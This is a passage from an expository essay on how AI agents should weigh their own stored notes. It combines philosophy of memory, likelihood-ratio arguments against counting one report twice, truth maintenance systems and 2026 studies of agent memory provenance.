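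The encyclopedia also lists Harman as a proponent of one solution, epistemic conservatism. On this theory, believing something gives a person some reason to go on believing it, as long as nothing counts against it. The same entry describes a thought experiment that challenges the theory, in which a demon creates an exact mental duplicate of a man, including all his stored beliefs. When he is created, the duplicate has no past beliefs to rely on, yet his beliefs seem as reasonable as the original man's. An engineer who copies a memory store into a new agent does much the same thing as the demon. The testimony view handles this case easily, because the copied notes are as informative to the new agent as to the old one, provided both know how the notes came about.

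Forgetting doubts is more controversial. Jennifer Lackey argues in *Memory as a generative epistemic source* (2005) that memory can turn an unjustified belief into a justified one. In one of her cases, Nora's friends have convinced her that atheists are unreliable. Calvin, an atheist who is very reliable, tells her that Hitler was raised a Christian. Caught off guard, she believes him. Years later she has forgotten her view about atheists but still believes what Calvin said. According to Lackey, Nora now knows that Hitler was raised a Christian, though she didn't know it when Calvin told her.

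Senor replies that if forgotten evidence can continue to support a belief, a forgotten reason for doubt can continue to undermine it. In Lackey's other case, Arthur believes a true report that the mayor takes bribes and doesn't notice that the media are falsely denying it. Lackey thinks he comes to know it once the media's cover-up is exposed, although he never hears about that either. Senor compares Arthur to someone who dodges the sales tax on a car. Repealing the tax later doesn't make the original purchase legitimate. Senor adds that even if Lackey is right about Nora, Nora's memory has only removed an obstacle to the support that Calvin's statement already gave, without adding any new support.

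Nora's case is persuasive partly because the doubt she forgot was a prejudice. Suppose instead that on Monday the agent had good evidence that its colleague is often wrong about migrations, but left this out of its note. On Thursday, it reads the note and has no doubts. It may well be reasoning correctly from the information it has, but it is worse informed than it was on Monday.

### Otto's notebook

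In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. Their reasons are that he consults the notebook constantly, can easily access its contents, accepts them automatically, and accepted them once before, when he wrote them down. They are less sure that the last condition is necessary.

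An agent's store could meet the first three conditions if the software searched it before every action and the agent accepted whatever the search returned. It might not meet the fourth, because people or other programs may be able to write to the store.

But whether the store counts as part of the agent's mind doesn't settle how much the agent should trust it. Otto's notebook resembles memory partly because he automatically accepts what he reads in it, and this also makes the notebook dangerous to rely on. If someone altered the address, he would go to the wrong street.

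Barnett (2015), in *Is memory merely testimony from one's former self?*, rejects what he calls the diary model of human memory. He argues that memory and a diary play different psychological roles, and that this affects what each can justify. In his main example, a detective examines some clues and concludes that Professor Plum is the murderer. Later, without recalling the clues, the detective tells the chief of police that Plum did it. Barnett denies that the detective's memory is merely testimony from a former self.

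A language-model agent in a new session seems closer to the chief than to the detective, because it has a written conclusion but none of the thinking behind it. So even if Barnett is right about people, the agent's notes are a diary, and it should treat them as evidence. The preservation view fits better within a single session, where the agent builds on steps it has just taken and the original message is still in its prompt.

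### Counting one report once

Likelihood ratios show what each view implies. Suppose the agent gives even odds to n, the statement that the database is on the new server. It then receives a message that is 4 times as probable if n is true as if n is false. Its odds rise to 4:1, a probability of 80%, and it writes a note. The table shows what happens when it reads the note later.

| What the agent has when it reads the note | Ratio for everything it has | Odds of n |
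|---|---|---|
| The belief it formed earlier, at 4:1, and the note | 4 × 1 | 4:1 |
| Only the note, which it writes exactly when such a message arrives | 4 | 4:1 |
| The message and the note, which it knows came from the message | 4 × 1 | 4:1 |
| The message and the note, which it counts separately | 4 × 4 | 16:1 |

In the first and third rows, the note has a ratio of 1 because the agent has already taken the message into account. Given the message, the agent was equally likely to write the note whether n was true or false, so finding the note provides no further evidence. In the second row, the agent has forgotten the message and gone back to even odds. The note then appears in the same circumstances as the message, so it has the same ratio.

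In the last row, the agent double-counts its evidence, which raises its confidence from 80% to 94%. This is the same mistake as treating six people who repeated one chat post as independent sources.

If the store also contains a summary that repeats the claim and the agent counts that too, the odds reach 64:1, or more than 98%. In the earlier example, switching off a server in use was 50 times as bad as leaving an unused one running, so the agent needed to be at least 98% sure. If it takes the move to mean that nobody needs the old server, three copies of one remark would be enough to make it switch the server off.

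Theories of human memory face a similar problem of double counting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of epistemic conservatism object that a person who remembers p would have two reasons to believe it, one from remembering it and one from having believed it before. Remembering would then increase the justification, which seems wrong. Matthew McGrath replies that two sufficient causes of a belief needn't justify it more than one would. So the agent can treat its note as a belief it has kept or as fresh testimony, but must not count it as both.

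Often the agent won't know whether a note came from a message that it has also retrieved. Suppose any source reports n with probability 0.8 if n is true and 0.2 if it is false, and there is a 50% chance that the note merely copies the message. Otherwise it comes from a second, independent source. The probability that both the message and the note support n is then

- 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.72 if n is true, and
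- 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.12 if n is false.

The combined ratio is 6, much closer to the 4 for a copy than to the 16 for independent sources. An agent that is unsure where a note came from should therefore give it little extra weight.

### A limit on what a note can be worth

It is unrealistic to assume that the agent writes the note exactly when one kind of message arrives. The agent might write the same sentence after a firm statement, a hesitant one, or no message at all. The note's ratio is then an average over these cases.

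Let r stand for any report that might have reached the agent before it decided whether to write, including no report. If several things reached it, r stands for all of them together. Write λ(r) for the likelihood ratio of r, and w(r) for the probability that the agent writes the note after receiving r. Assume that every r is possible whether or not n is true, and that writing depends only on r, so that w(r) is the same in both cases. Then

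P(note | n) = Σ w(r) · P(r | n)

P(note | ¬n) = Σ w(r) · P(r | ¬n)

By definition, P(r | n) = λ(r) · P(r | ¬n). Substituting this into the first line and dividing by the second gives

P(note | n) / P(note | ¬n) = Σ q(r) · λ(r), where q(r) = w(r) · P(r | ¬n) / P(note | ¬n)

Each weight q(r) is the probability, if n is false, that r was the report behind the note. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so the note's ratio is a weighted average of the ratios of the reports that could have produced it. It is therefore no higher than the highest of those ratios and no lower than the lowest.

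Here is an example with three possibilities:

| What reaches the agent | Probability if n is true | Probability if n is false | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The database has moved" | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 |
| "I think the database has moved" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| No message | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.43 |

If the agent writes the note only after the firm message, the note's likelihood ratio is 4. If it writes the same note after either message, dropping the hedge, the ratio is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If it would write the note whatever happened, the ratio is 1, and the note provides no evidence.

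The agent that writes the same note after either message is 60% confident when it writes the note after the hesitant message and 80% confident after the firm one. A later session that has only the note should be 70% confident. Forgetting which message it received therefore raises the agent's confidence if the message was hesitant, much as forgetting her prejudice does for Nora, and lowers it if the message was firm. Lackey seems to be right that a belief can be better supported after a person forgets something, given what they now have, than it was before. Senor also seems right that memory adds no support of its own, since the gains in some cases come from pooling them with others where there are losses.

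The reader can apply the right ratio only if it knows how the writer decides what to write. If it assumes notes always come from firm messages, it will be 80% confident when it should be 70%.

The limit no longer holds if something else linked to the truth affects which notes are in the store. For example, if an administrator deletes half of the false notes and none of the true ones, a surviving note's ratio rises from 4 to 8. The model's own biases don't raise the ratio, because a model that expects migrations to succeed may write "moved" too readily whether or not the database has moved. If the same model later reads the note and agrees with it, that agreement is no additional evidence.

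Records of raw material are different because the agent can learn things from them that the writer never noticed. Senor accepts Lackey's point that people can recall a scene and form a new, justified belief about a detail they had overlooked. An agent that keeps the colleague's full message could likewise find a detail that was unimportant on Monday. Tooming and Miyazono, in *Prospects for epistemic generationism about memory*, go further and argue that human memory sometimes produces new justification when it fills in missing parts of an event, though they set demanding conditions for this.

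### When an agent should trust its future beliefs

The agent also has to think ahead when it writes a note, because it is deciding what a later session will believe. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which tells people to defer to the beliefs they expect to have:

P₀(H | P₁(H) = x) = x

Here P₀ is a person's probability now and P₁ is their probability later. If someone is sure that tomorrow morning they will be 70% confident of rain, they should be 70% confident now. This makes sense if they expect to learn something in between and respond to it well.

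Hedden discusses two kinds of counterexample. Someone who plans to go drinking may expect to believe later that they can drive home safely, but that is no reason to believe it now. Someone eating cereal may expect to have no idea in ten years what they ate today, but they shouldn't doubt what they're eating while the bowl is in front of them. Several philosophers have therefore added an exception for cases where people expect to be irrational or to have lost evidence.

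Both exceptions are relevant to notes. Suppose the agent is 80% confident on Monday and knows that on Friday its software will retrieve both the message and the note, and that it will count them separately. It can predict that it will be 94% confident on Friday. It should label the note as a copy of the message, rather than become 94% confident now, as unmodified Reflection would require. Developers can also check whether an agent's average confidence in its stored claims rises over several sessions in which it learns nothing new. If it does, the agent is probably double counting.

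Such an agent is also easy to exploit. On Monday it would think 80 cents a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays a dollar if n is true. On Friday it would think 94 cents a fair price to buy the ticket back, and it would lose 14 cents whether or not n is true. Van Fraassen used arguments of this type to support Reflection. Hedden thinks they beg the question. Two different people can each make sensible bets that together guarantee a loss, and he sees no reason to judge two stages of one person differently. Briggs argues that some sets of bets reveal incoherence, while others reveal only that a person distrusts their own future judgement. The agent on Monday has good reason for this distrust, because on Friday it will mistakenly count one message twice.

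Frank Arntzenius's Shangri-La case (2003) involves lost evidence. A traveller goes to Shangri-La by the mountains if a fair coin lands heads and by the sea if it lands tails. If the traveller arrives by sea, guardians replace the memory of the sea with a memory of the mountains. The traveller knows all this. The coin lands heads, and the traveller walks through the mountains, certain of the route. What should they believe about the route once they arrive?

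Arntzenius argues that the traveller should be only 50% confident that they came by the mountains, although nobody has touched their memory. They would remember mountains whichever way they came, so the memory has a likelihood ratio of 1, like the note that the agent would write whatever happened. While still in the mountains, the traveller can foresee this loss of confidence, so Reflection would require them to doubt what they can plainly see.

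Weatherson uses the case to examine the view that evidence depends only on a person's present state. He imagines that the traveller, Hugh, wears a hidden camera while Laurie watches the journey on a screen far away. Both saw the mountains, so that night they may seem to have the same evidence, yet many people think that only Laurie should still be confident. One natural explanation is that their evidence is what they now seem to remember, and the guardians might have replaced Hugh's memory but not Laurie's. Weatherson rejects this explanation because he thinks that facts people learned in the past can remain part of their evidence. The practical lesson for an agent is that a record is worth far more if the guardians could not have rewritten it.

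Schwarz argues in *Shangri La Variations* that if travellers on the mountain path could choose how their beliefs will change at the gate, and wanted those beliefs to be as accurate as possible, they should plan to remain confident. That is surely right for someone who knows which path they are on. But a developer who writes one rule for every session that might read a note is choosing before the coin lands. If accuracy means a low squared error, a rule of full confidence has no error after heads and an error of 1 after tails, for an average of 0.5. A rule of 50% confidence has an error of 0.25 either way. So the developer should prefer the cautious rule, even though full confidence would be more accurate in some sessions.

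### Can language models tell their own words from a user's?

An agent can't avoid double counting if it mistakes its own words for someone else's. Psychologists call the ability to tell whether a remembered event was perceived or imagined "reality monitoring". In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested six open models with a task adapted from research on people. The models were four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

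In each trial, the model either received a pair of words and copied the second one, or received one word and made up a second to go with it. It later judged whether the second word came from outside or from itself, and rated its confidence from 1 to 6. The model wrote the second word in both cases, so it couldn't answer just by checking whether the word appeared in its own output.

In the first experiment, which had 3,456 trials, the question came straight after each word pair. All six models recognised their own words every time, but their accuracy on supplied words varied widely. Llama 3.3 got 94% right when it did the whole task in one reply and 100% when the task was spread over four turns. The smaller standard Gemma model got 48% right in the four-turn version, about the same as guessing. Some errors arose because models had failed to copy the supplied word correctly, which makes the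 word's source much harder to judge.

The second experiment is closer to an agent's situation. Each model first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, then answered questions about where the words had come from, all within one conversation. In half of the conversations, the model was told after each answer whether that answer was right. There were 4,800 conversations and 72,000 judgements.

| | Supplied words judged correctly | Own words judged correctly |
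|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 76% | 38% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models attributed 62% of their own words to the user, compared with 76% of the words the user had supplied. Their apparently better performance on supplied words largely reflects a bias towards answering "external". The likelihood ratio for that answer is only about 1.2 (76% divided by 62%). If half of the words came from each source, a judgement of "external" would make it just 55% likely that the user had supplied the word.

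Models varied widely around these averages. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated d′, a measure of how well a model separates the two kinds of word regardless of bias. A value of 0 means the model can't separate them at all, and 2 corresponds to about 84% correct for an unbiased judge. Most models scored near 0 without feedback, but Llama 3.3 scored 2.0 with the shorter list and 1.6 with the longer one.

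Feedback raised Llama 3.3's score on the shorter list to 2.3, but the model then tended to be more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. It lowered the smaller standard Gemma model's score to −0.95, which means the model could partly tell the words apart but systematically gave the wrong answer. Across all the models, confidence was almost the same for correct and incorrect judgements, so an agent couldn't use it to decide which attributions to trust.

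These results have several limitations. Much stronger models now exist, and Llama 3.3's scores show that poor source judgement isn't inevitable. The task also used single, related words, which may be harder to trace to their source than a claim about a particular server. The researchers left the context length at their software's default. If that was too short for the longer conversations, some errors may have occurred because text was no longer in the model's context.

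A store can make the task even harder. In the experiment, the conversation showed which words the user had supplied. A bare note lacks that context, so an agent that wrote "The database is on the new server" as a guess could later mistake it for a colleague's report. If it then applied a ratio of 4, its confidence would rise from 50% to 80% without any evidence.

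## Keeping the reasons for a belief or only the belief

Suppose the agent's store contains two notes, "The database is on the new server" and "It is safe to switch off the old server". The agent wrote the second only because it believed the first, and it now learns that the first is false. The second could still be true, since the company might no longer use that database. Should the agent still believe the second note?

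Foundations theories allow an agent to hold a belief only while it has a satisfactory reason for it. The chain of reasons must end in beliefs that need no further support, and it cannot be circular. Coherence theories usually let an agent keep a belief for as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, however the agent acquired it. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, treats AGM as the main example of a coherence theory and his 1979 "truth maintenance" software as the main example of a foundations theory.

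### The case for keeping only the belief

Gilbert Harman defended the coherence side in 1986. People seldom remember why they believe something, and experiments have found that they often keep a belief even after the original evidence for it has been discredited. Harman, an epistemic conservative, didn't think this was a failing.

Peter Gärdenfors argues in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990) that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" (quoted in Doyle). He thinks the benefits are much smaller than the effort, because people rarely have to withdraw a justification and so would never use most of the records.

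Gärdenfors also argues that a plausibility ordering can do much of what stored reasons do. For example, if the agent uses its original ranking of the four server states and gives up its belief about the database, it also gives up its belief that it can switch off the old server, although it has stored no link between the two.

Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, finds that Harman repeatedly argues in his book that one of two methods is too hard, so the other must be the rational one. Whether this kind of argument works depends on who has to use the method. A computer can easily store thousands of justifications that a person couldn't remember, so difficulty is a weaker objection for a software agent, at least once it knows which justifications to store.

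Doyle also points out that Gärdenfors never compares how much computation the two approaches need. When justifications have no exceptions, the time needed to update beliefs grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved. With exceptions it can grow exponentially, but so can the time needed for revision with a fixed ordering. If the ordering has to reflect every new inference, the agent must also keep changing it, and AGM doesn't specify how.

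Recovering reasons from an ordering can also miss them when each is enough on its own to support the belief. By Gärdenfors's best definition, one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. Suppose a colleague's message and a migration log independently support the claim that the database has moved. The agent could give up either one and still believe the claim, so neither counts as a reason for it under this definition.

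Doyle replies to Harman that a foundations theory can include conservatism. The agent gives each belief a standing justification that holds unless something directly challenges the belief. Doyle adds that recording reasons doesn't oblige an agent to act on them every time. The agent can keep them for explanations or use them to decide what to recheck.

*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. The remaining practical question is which information is easier to record and keep correct. Doyle thinks it is usually the justifications, because each one matches an inference the agent has just made. Pollock and Gillies, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, object more fundamentally to theories that use only an agent's beliefs and the logical relations between them. They argue that an account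 of revision must also include the arguments that support those beliefs.

### How a truth maintenance system withdraws a plan

Doyle's system keeps a list of nodes, which can stand for beliefs, plans or anything else the agent tracks. A node is "in" if the agent currently accepts it and "out" if it doesn't. A claim and its negation can both be out, so being out doesn't mean being false.

A justification consists of the nodes that must be in, the nodes that must be out, and the node it supports. The server example needs five justifications.

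| | Must be in | Must be out | Supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nothing | m: the colleague reported that the database has moved |
| 2 | m | x: the colleague was wrong | n: the database is on the new server |
| 3 | Nothing | Nothing | u: nothing else uses the old server |
| 4 | n and u | Nothing | s: it is safe to switch off the old server |
| 5 | s | Nothing | d: the plan to switch it off tonight |

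At first x is out, so all the other nodes are in. Suppose the monitoring tool then reports that the database is on the old server, and the agent decides to believe it:

1. The agent adds x, "the colleague was wrong", as a premise.
2. Justification 2 requires x to be out, so it no longer holds. Nothing else supports n, so n goes out.
3. Justification 4 requires n, so s goes out.
4. Justification 5 requires s, so the plan d goes out too.
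5. The nodes m and u stay in. The colleague did send the message, and the tool's report doesn't affect what else uses the old server.

The system doesn't delete anything. If the agent later finds that the tool was showing an outdated record, it can withdraw x, and n, s and d all come back in. If a migration log had independently supported n, n would have stayed in when its other support failed, and so would s and d. The agent might then have had to deal with a contradiction between the log and the tool.

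The ban on circular support helps an agent that rereads its own notes. Suppose it infers from "the database has moved" that the old server is safe to switch off. In a later session it reads that conclusion and infers that the database has moved. Each belief now has a justification that cites the other. If the colleague's message was the only outside support and that support fails, the agent stops believing both, because the ban prevents them from supporting each other.

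These benefits depend on how the agent enters its notes. If it stores "The database is on the new server" as a premise, like m and u, the claim needs no other support, so discrediting the colleague has no effect on n, s or d. The note should instead have a justification that leads back to the message.

The system also has to handle conflicts, but it doesn't represent what its nodes mean, so the agent must mark "on the new server" and "on the old server" as contradictory. The system then traces the support for both claims back to assumptions, which are nodes accepted only while some other node is not, and rejects one of those assumptions. This procedure, called dependency-directed backtracking, finds candidates for rejection but doesn't compare the reliability of their sources, so a source-sensitive agent has to do that itself. If both claims rest only on premises and justifications without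 exceptions, the system leaves the contradiction in place.

### Labelling each belief with its assumptions

de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, objects that Doyle's system can consider only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. To compare what follows if the colleague is right with what follows if the tool is right, the agent has to switch one set of beliefs off and the other on. De Kleer's system instead labels each node with every smallest set of assumptions that is enough to derive it.

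Let C be the assumption that the colleague is right, T that the tool is right, and U that the company's inventory is right to list nothing else on the old server.

| Node | Label |
|---|---|
| The database is on the new server | {C} |
| The database is on the old server | {T} |
| It is safe to switch off the old server | {C, U} |
| The plan to switch it off tonight | {C, U} |

The first two nodes contradict each other, so the system records {C, T} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't all be true. It doesn't have to reject either assumption. To see what follows if the tool and the inventory are right, the agent looks for labels contained in {T, U}. Under those assumptions, the database is on the old server and the plan has no support, though it has support under {C, U}. The agent can see that the plan depends on the disputed assumption C and check C before acting.

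If a migration log independently supports the move, the system adds an assumption, L, that the log is right. The label for "on the new server" then contains {C} and {L}, and the label for the plan contains {C, U} and {L, U}.

These labels can also help prevent double counting. Suppose the agent copies the colleague's message into a note, and K is the assumption that it copied the message correctly. The note supports the claim only if both C and K hold. Since {C} is enough on its own, the system leaves the larger set {C, K} out of the label, and the note doesn't appear as a second source. But if the agent doesn't record where the note came from, the label becomes {C}, {K}, as though there were two independent reasons.

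With n assumptions there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million for 20 assumptions. De Kleer's system avoids listing them all, but he acknowledges that it suits tasks that require many solutions better than those that require one. The labels also don't measure reliability, since a stranger's remark and an administrator's check each count as one assumption.

### PACMI: passing a correction on to dependent memories

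Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply truth maintenance to memories written in ordinary language. When new evidence arrives, a language model compares it with existing memories, and fixed rules help decide which ones it replaces. The system then follows stored links to other memories that depend on those. Each memory has one of four states, listed here from most to least suitable for questions about the present:

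| State | Meaning | In the server example |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The agent can use it normally | The inventory of the old server |
| Needs verification | It depends on something that has changed | "It is safe to switch off the old server" |
| Historical only | It is mainly for questions about the past | The plan to switch the server off |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | "The database is on the new server" |

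Two types of link determine how far a correction spreads. When a memory is replaced, any memory it "supports" needs verification, and any decision that "used" that dependent memory becomes historical only. A memory reached by several paths receives the lowest of the resulting states, so a second, intact support doesn't protect it from a downgrade, as it would in Doyle's system. This is less of a problem for a memory that only needs checking than for a decision that becomes historical only while it still has good support.

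Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases. Each case contained six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions: one about the present, one that assumed an outdated fact, and one about the past. PACMI got 3 of the 300 questions wrong, compared with 29 for the best alternative, modelled on the A-mem memory system. The whole difference came from the questions that assumed an outdated fact.

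The test provides much weaker support for passing corrections along links. Removing that step raised errors from 3 to 11, but the difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.057). That p-value implies that the two versions never failed on the same question, so the full system made three mistakes that the simpler version avoided. Removing a separate check for outdated assumptions raised errors much more, from 3 to 50 on the 100 questions designed to contain such assumptions.

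The cases were probably too small to show much benefit from the links. PACMI could put five entries in the prompt, and the new evidence was among them 98.7% of the time, so the model could often work out without the links that a plan no longer made sense. In a store of thousands of notes, a search for "database" might miss the note "It is safe to switch off the old server" because it doesn't contain the word, but a stored link would still lead to it.

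Annotators supplied the links between existing memories, and every case had the same chain of three memories. PACMI's perfect score at identifying affected memories therefore confirms only that the software followed the links correctly, as Wang and colleagues point out. They didn't test links inferred by a model or links with deliberate errors. The cases also didn't include a linked memory that should have stayed active, so they couldn't reveal whether the system withdraws too many memories.

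The results do give a good reason to keep old entries. A comparison system that rewrote memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly. The agent can't use its old belief about the database to tell where the database is now, but it may need that belief to explain why it once planned to switch off a server.

### WikiTrace: checking a lesson against the run behind it

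An agent can use its records without automatically withdrawing beliefs. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built WikiTrace for agents that learn lessons from earlier tasks. Each lesson links to a summary of why the original attempt succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that attempt. The agent is prompted to consult these if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed attempt, and again whenever an action fails.

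Lessons are often wrong because the system has information on whether a whole attempt succeeded but not on which action caused the result. In one household task, an older memory system had stored the rule that the task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp, although the attempt behind the rule showed otherwise. An agent following the rule failed a task that it could solve without memory.

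Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments and customer service. They also tested an agent with the same lessons but no links and no instruction to look things up.

| | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved without memory |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (on repeat attempts) |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

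Reading the old records explains at most part of the 3.2-point gain over lessons alone. In the text-based tasks, the WikiTrace agent also did better than lessons alone on attempts where it never opened a record. It reported using fewer lessons on those attempts, so the instruction to check may have made it more selective. The records still seem to matter, because the advantage was larger when the agent opened one. It was greatest, at 17.3 points, when a failed action led the agent to look up a specific fact. But the agent chose when to look, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of what it read.

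WikiTrace's software links each lesson to the attempt it came from as it extracts the lesson. It handles each attempt separately, so every lesson has one clear origin, and it never edits or deletes a lesson. This makes the links reliable but leaves duplicates and contradictions for the agent to sort out. WikiTrace also puts every lesson into the prompt, which would become impractical with a large enough memory. A correctly linked lesson can still be false, because the original attempt may not contain enough evidence to show why it failed.

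### Do an agent's citations support its notes?

Another option is to have the model cite its evidence when it writes a note. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, introduce DerivAudit, a procedure for checking whether the interaction history supports what a system writes into memory. They checked 400 memories from two collections of long conversations, first against only the passages the writer had cited and then also against other passages from before the memory was written.

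The cited passages were insufficient for 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. In about 60% of these cases, the wider history supplied the missing support, so the memory was sound but its citations were incomplete. Of the 391 memories that could be settled with the wider history, 78 (20%) were still unsupported or contradicted. Two language models made most of these judgements, and people who reviewed a sample agreed with 96% of those they checked.

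Some memories combined true facts into a false or unsupported claim. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy and, separately, had a supportive social network. The agent stored a memory that she was building the academy with her network's support. Each part has an obvious source, but no passage shows that she had started or that anyone was helping with the academy. An agent could likewise combine "the database has moved" with "the old server is due for replacement" and write that the company moved the database because the server was being replaced.

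Liu and Zhao then asked three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, to decide which memories to store. Depending on the model and method, they accepted between 59% and 90% of the unsupported memories. Showing them more history helped them keep sound memories with incomplete citations. Gemma went from keeping 58% of these to 96%, but it also went from accepting 67% of unsupported memories to 77%. More passages can supply missing evidence but can also make an unsupported connection look plausible.

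Stricter checking caused the opposite problem. When the models had to confirm four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of sound memories fell from 93% to 3% and Llama's from 97% to 36%, while Qwen's barely changed. Stronger models may do better, but a longer list of checks is not dependable on its own.

### When the links are wrong or missing

In Doyle's system, the program that draws an inference also reports the justification. A language model that writes a note in ordinary text produces no such record unless the surrounding software prompts it to. The software can reliably record which conversation a note came from, but that conversation may contain dozens of claims. Only the model can report which of them it relied on, and its report may be incomplete or wrong.

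Different mistakes have different effects when the agent discovers that its colleague was wrong:

| Mistake in the links | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent never recorded that the plan depends on the database having moved | The plan stays active |
| It recorded the colleague's message but not the independent migration log | It drops a claim that still has support |
| It recorded its own copy of the message as an independent source | The claim stays active without real support |
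| It linked an unrelated belief to the message | It withdraws or questions a belief for no reason |

When links can be missing, a correction is less likely to reach beliefs further along the chain. If the agent records each link with an independent probability of 50%, a correction to the database claim will reach "safe to switch off" half the time and the plan only a quarter of the time. An agent that assumes its links are complete may be worse off than one that knows it has none, because it will treat a plan the correction never reached as though it had been checked.

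Extra links usually do less harm if the agent rechecks the notes they lead to instead of deleting them. In the server example, a needless check takes a few seconds, while a missing link could lead the agent to switch off a server that is still in use. This is a reason to record doubtful links too, and to mark them as doubtful. The agent can still record too many links, since if every note depended on every other, it would have to recheck everything after each correction.

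The agent can also repair links later if it keeps the original material. Liu and Zhao could recover support for many poorly cited memories because the conversations were still available.

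## What is lost when memories are summarised and rewritten

An agent that keeps its original conversations can check its notes against them, but in most memory systems the agent works from a rewritten version. One reason is that a one-line note takes far less processing than the conversation it summarises.

Rewriting can also make a memory store easier to search. *Always-On Agents* (2026) names "undisciplined accumulation" as the typical failure of raw records, and *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) warns that a system that only adds and retrieves entries gradually fills up with noise. If an agent merges ten entries about the database into one, its search results have room for other entries.

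The best reason to summarise and rewrite memories is generalisation, since several episodes together may show something that none of them shows alone. *Use and Disuse* (2026) follows an agent through simulated household tasks. Early on, the agent ran out of moves while searching for an apple and then for a potato. It found both kinds of object in later episodes, and came to attribute the early failures in its memory to the number of moves that searching takes. The agent could easily have concluded from the first record alone that there was no apple to find.

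*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says that abstraction can help an agent apply what it has learned to new tasks, but that abstractions should not automatically replace the original records. A rewritten note may leave out details that a later session needs.

### Three losses in one note

On Monday the colleague wrote, "I think the database was moved to the new server." A careful note might read, "On Monday, a colleague said they thought the database had moved to the new server." The table shows what happens if the agent leaves out one detail at a time.

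| Detail left out | How the note might read | What a later session can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "On Monday, it seemed likely that the database had moved to the new server." | Trust the claim less if the colleague proves unreliable, or notice that another note repeats the same person's claim |
| Confidence | "On Monday, a colleague reported that the database had moved to the new server." | Tell a tentative remark from a firm statement |
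| Time | "A colleague thinks the database is on the new server." | Judge whether the database may have moved again since |

The agent's actual note, "The database is on the new server", leaves out "Monday", "a colleague" and "I think". *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) suggests why such omissions are so common. Developers tune memory systems for short entries, fast retrieval and correct answers, and dropping words that aren't part of the answer helps with all three. The agent can correctly answer "Where is the database?" without any of the omitted words.

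These omissions also make notes of firm reports less useful, because a note's weight is an average over the reports that could have produced it.

### Losing the source

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *When Memory Becomes Authority* with a benchmark called AuthMem-Bench. They use "authority" to mean what a claim permits an agent to do, which is different from the claim's reliability. A calendar tool may be right that a time slot is free, but that doesn't show that the user wants to book it. They call it authority collapse when a memory keeps a claim but loses the source information that limits how the agent may use it. For example, the agent might read a suggestion in a migration log that old servers be switched off after each migration, then store it as a standing instruction from its user.

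The benchmark uses 50 customer-service conversations about airlines, shops and telecoms. The researchers made seven pairs of histories from each conversation, 350 in total. The two histories in a pair contain the same claim and differ only in who makes it. In one pair, the user says that their home city is Asterhaven, an invented place. In the other history, a tool's output attributes this claim to a third party, and the user never confirms it. Other pairs test whether an outside procedure becomes the user's rule, or an assistant's suggestion becomes the user's decision.

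Zhan and colleagues combined seven memory-writing methods with seven models. Five methods used instructions adapted from the memory products Mem0 (two versions), LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and the researchers wrote the other two. A separate model judged the results without being shown which model and method had produced them. It counted a false upgrade when a memory presented an unconfirmed claim as a plain fact, preference, decision or rule.

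False upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with the older Mem0 instructions, stored none of the 350 unconfirmed claims. On average, the systems omitted 74.0% of the unconfirmed claims, stored 8.2% with their limits intact and falsely upgraded 17.8%. They therefore gave unwarranted authority to about two-thirds of the unconfirmed claims they stored.

The instructions greatly affected how often the model upgraded unconfirmed claims. It upgraded 47% of those it stored under the LangMem version, which calls for caveats on uncertain or reported information, and 96% under one of the researchers' own versions, which prohibits adding provenance.

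A system can also have a low rate of false upgrades simply because it stores little. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claim and required the model to store it, false upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8% of all unconfirmed claims. A further instruction to preserve who said what, and how firmly, reduced the rate to 9.9% with almost no change in how many claims the models stored. The researchers conclude that the main weakness is in the models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest average rate with ordinary instructions, made only 2 false upgrades in 350 with the careful ones. A good prompt can evidently prevent many false upgrades, although in normal use nobody marks the claim that needs care.

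The next experiment tested whether the lost information affects what agents do. Agents received a memory and a request that depended on it, such as a change to a user's profile. They were supposed to act only if the user had made the claim. These are the averages for seven models:

| What the agent saw | Acted when it should not have | Acted when it should have |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
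| The claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim alone and a general warning about unreliable memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
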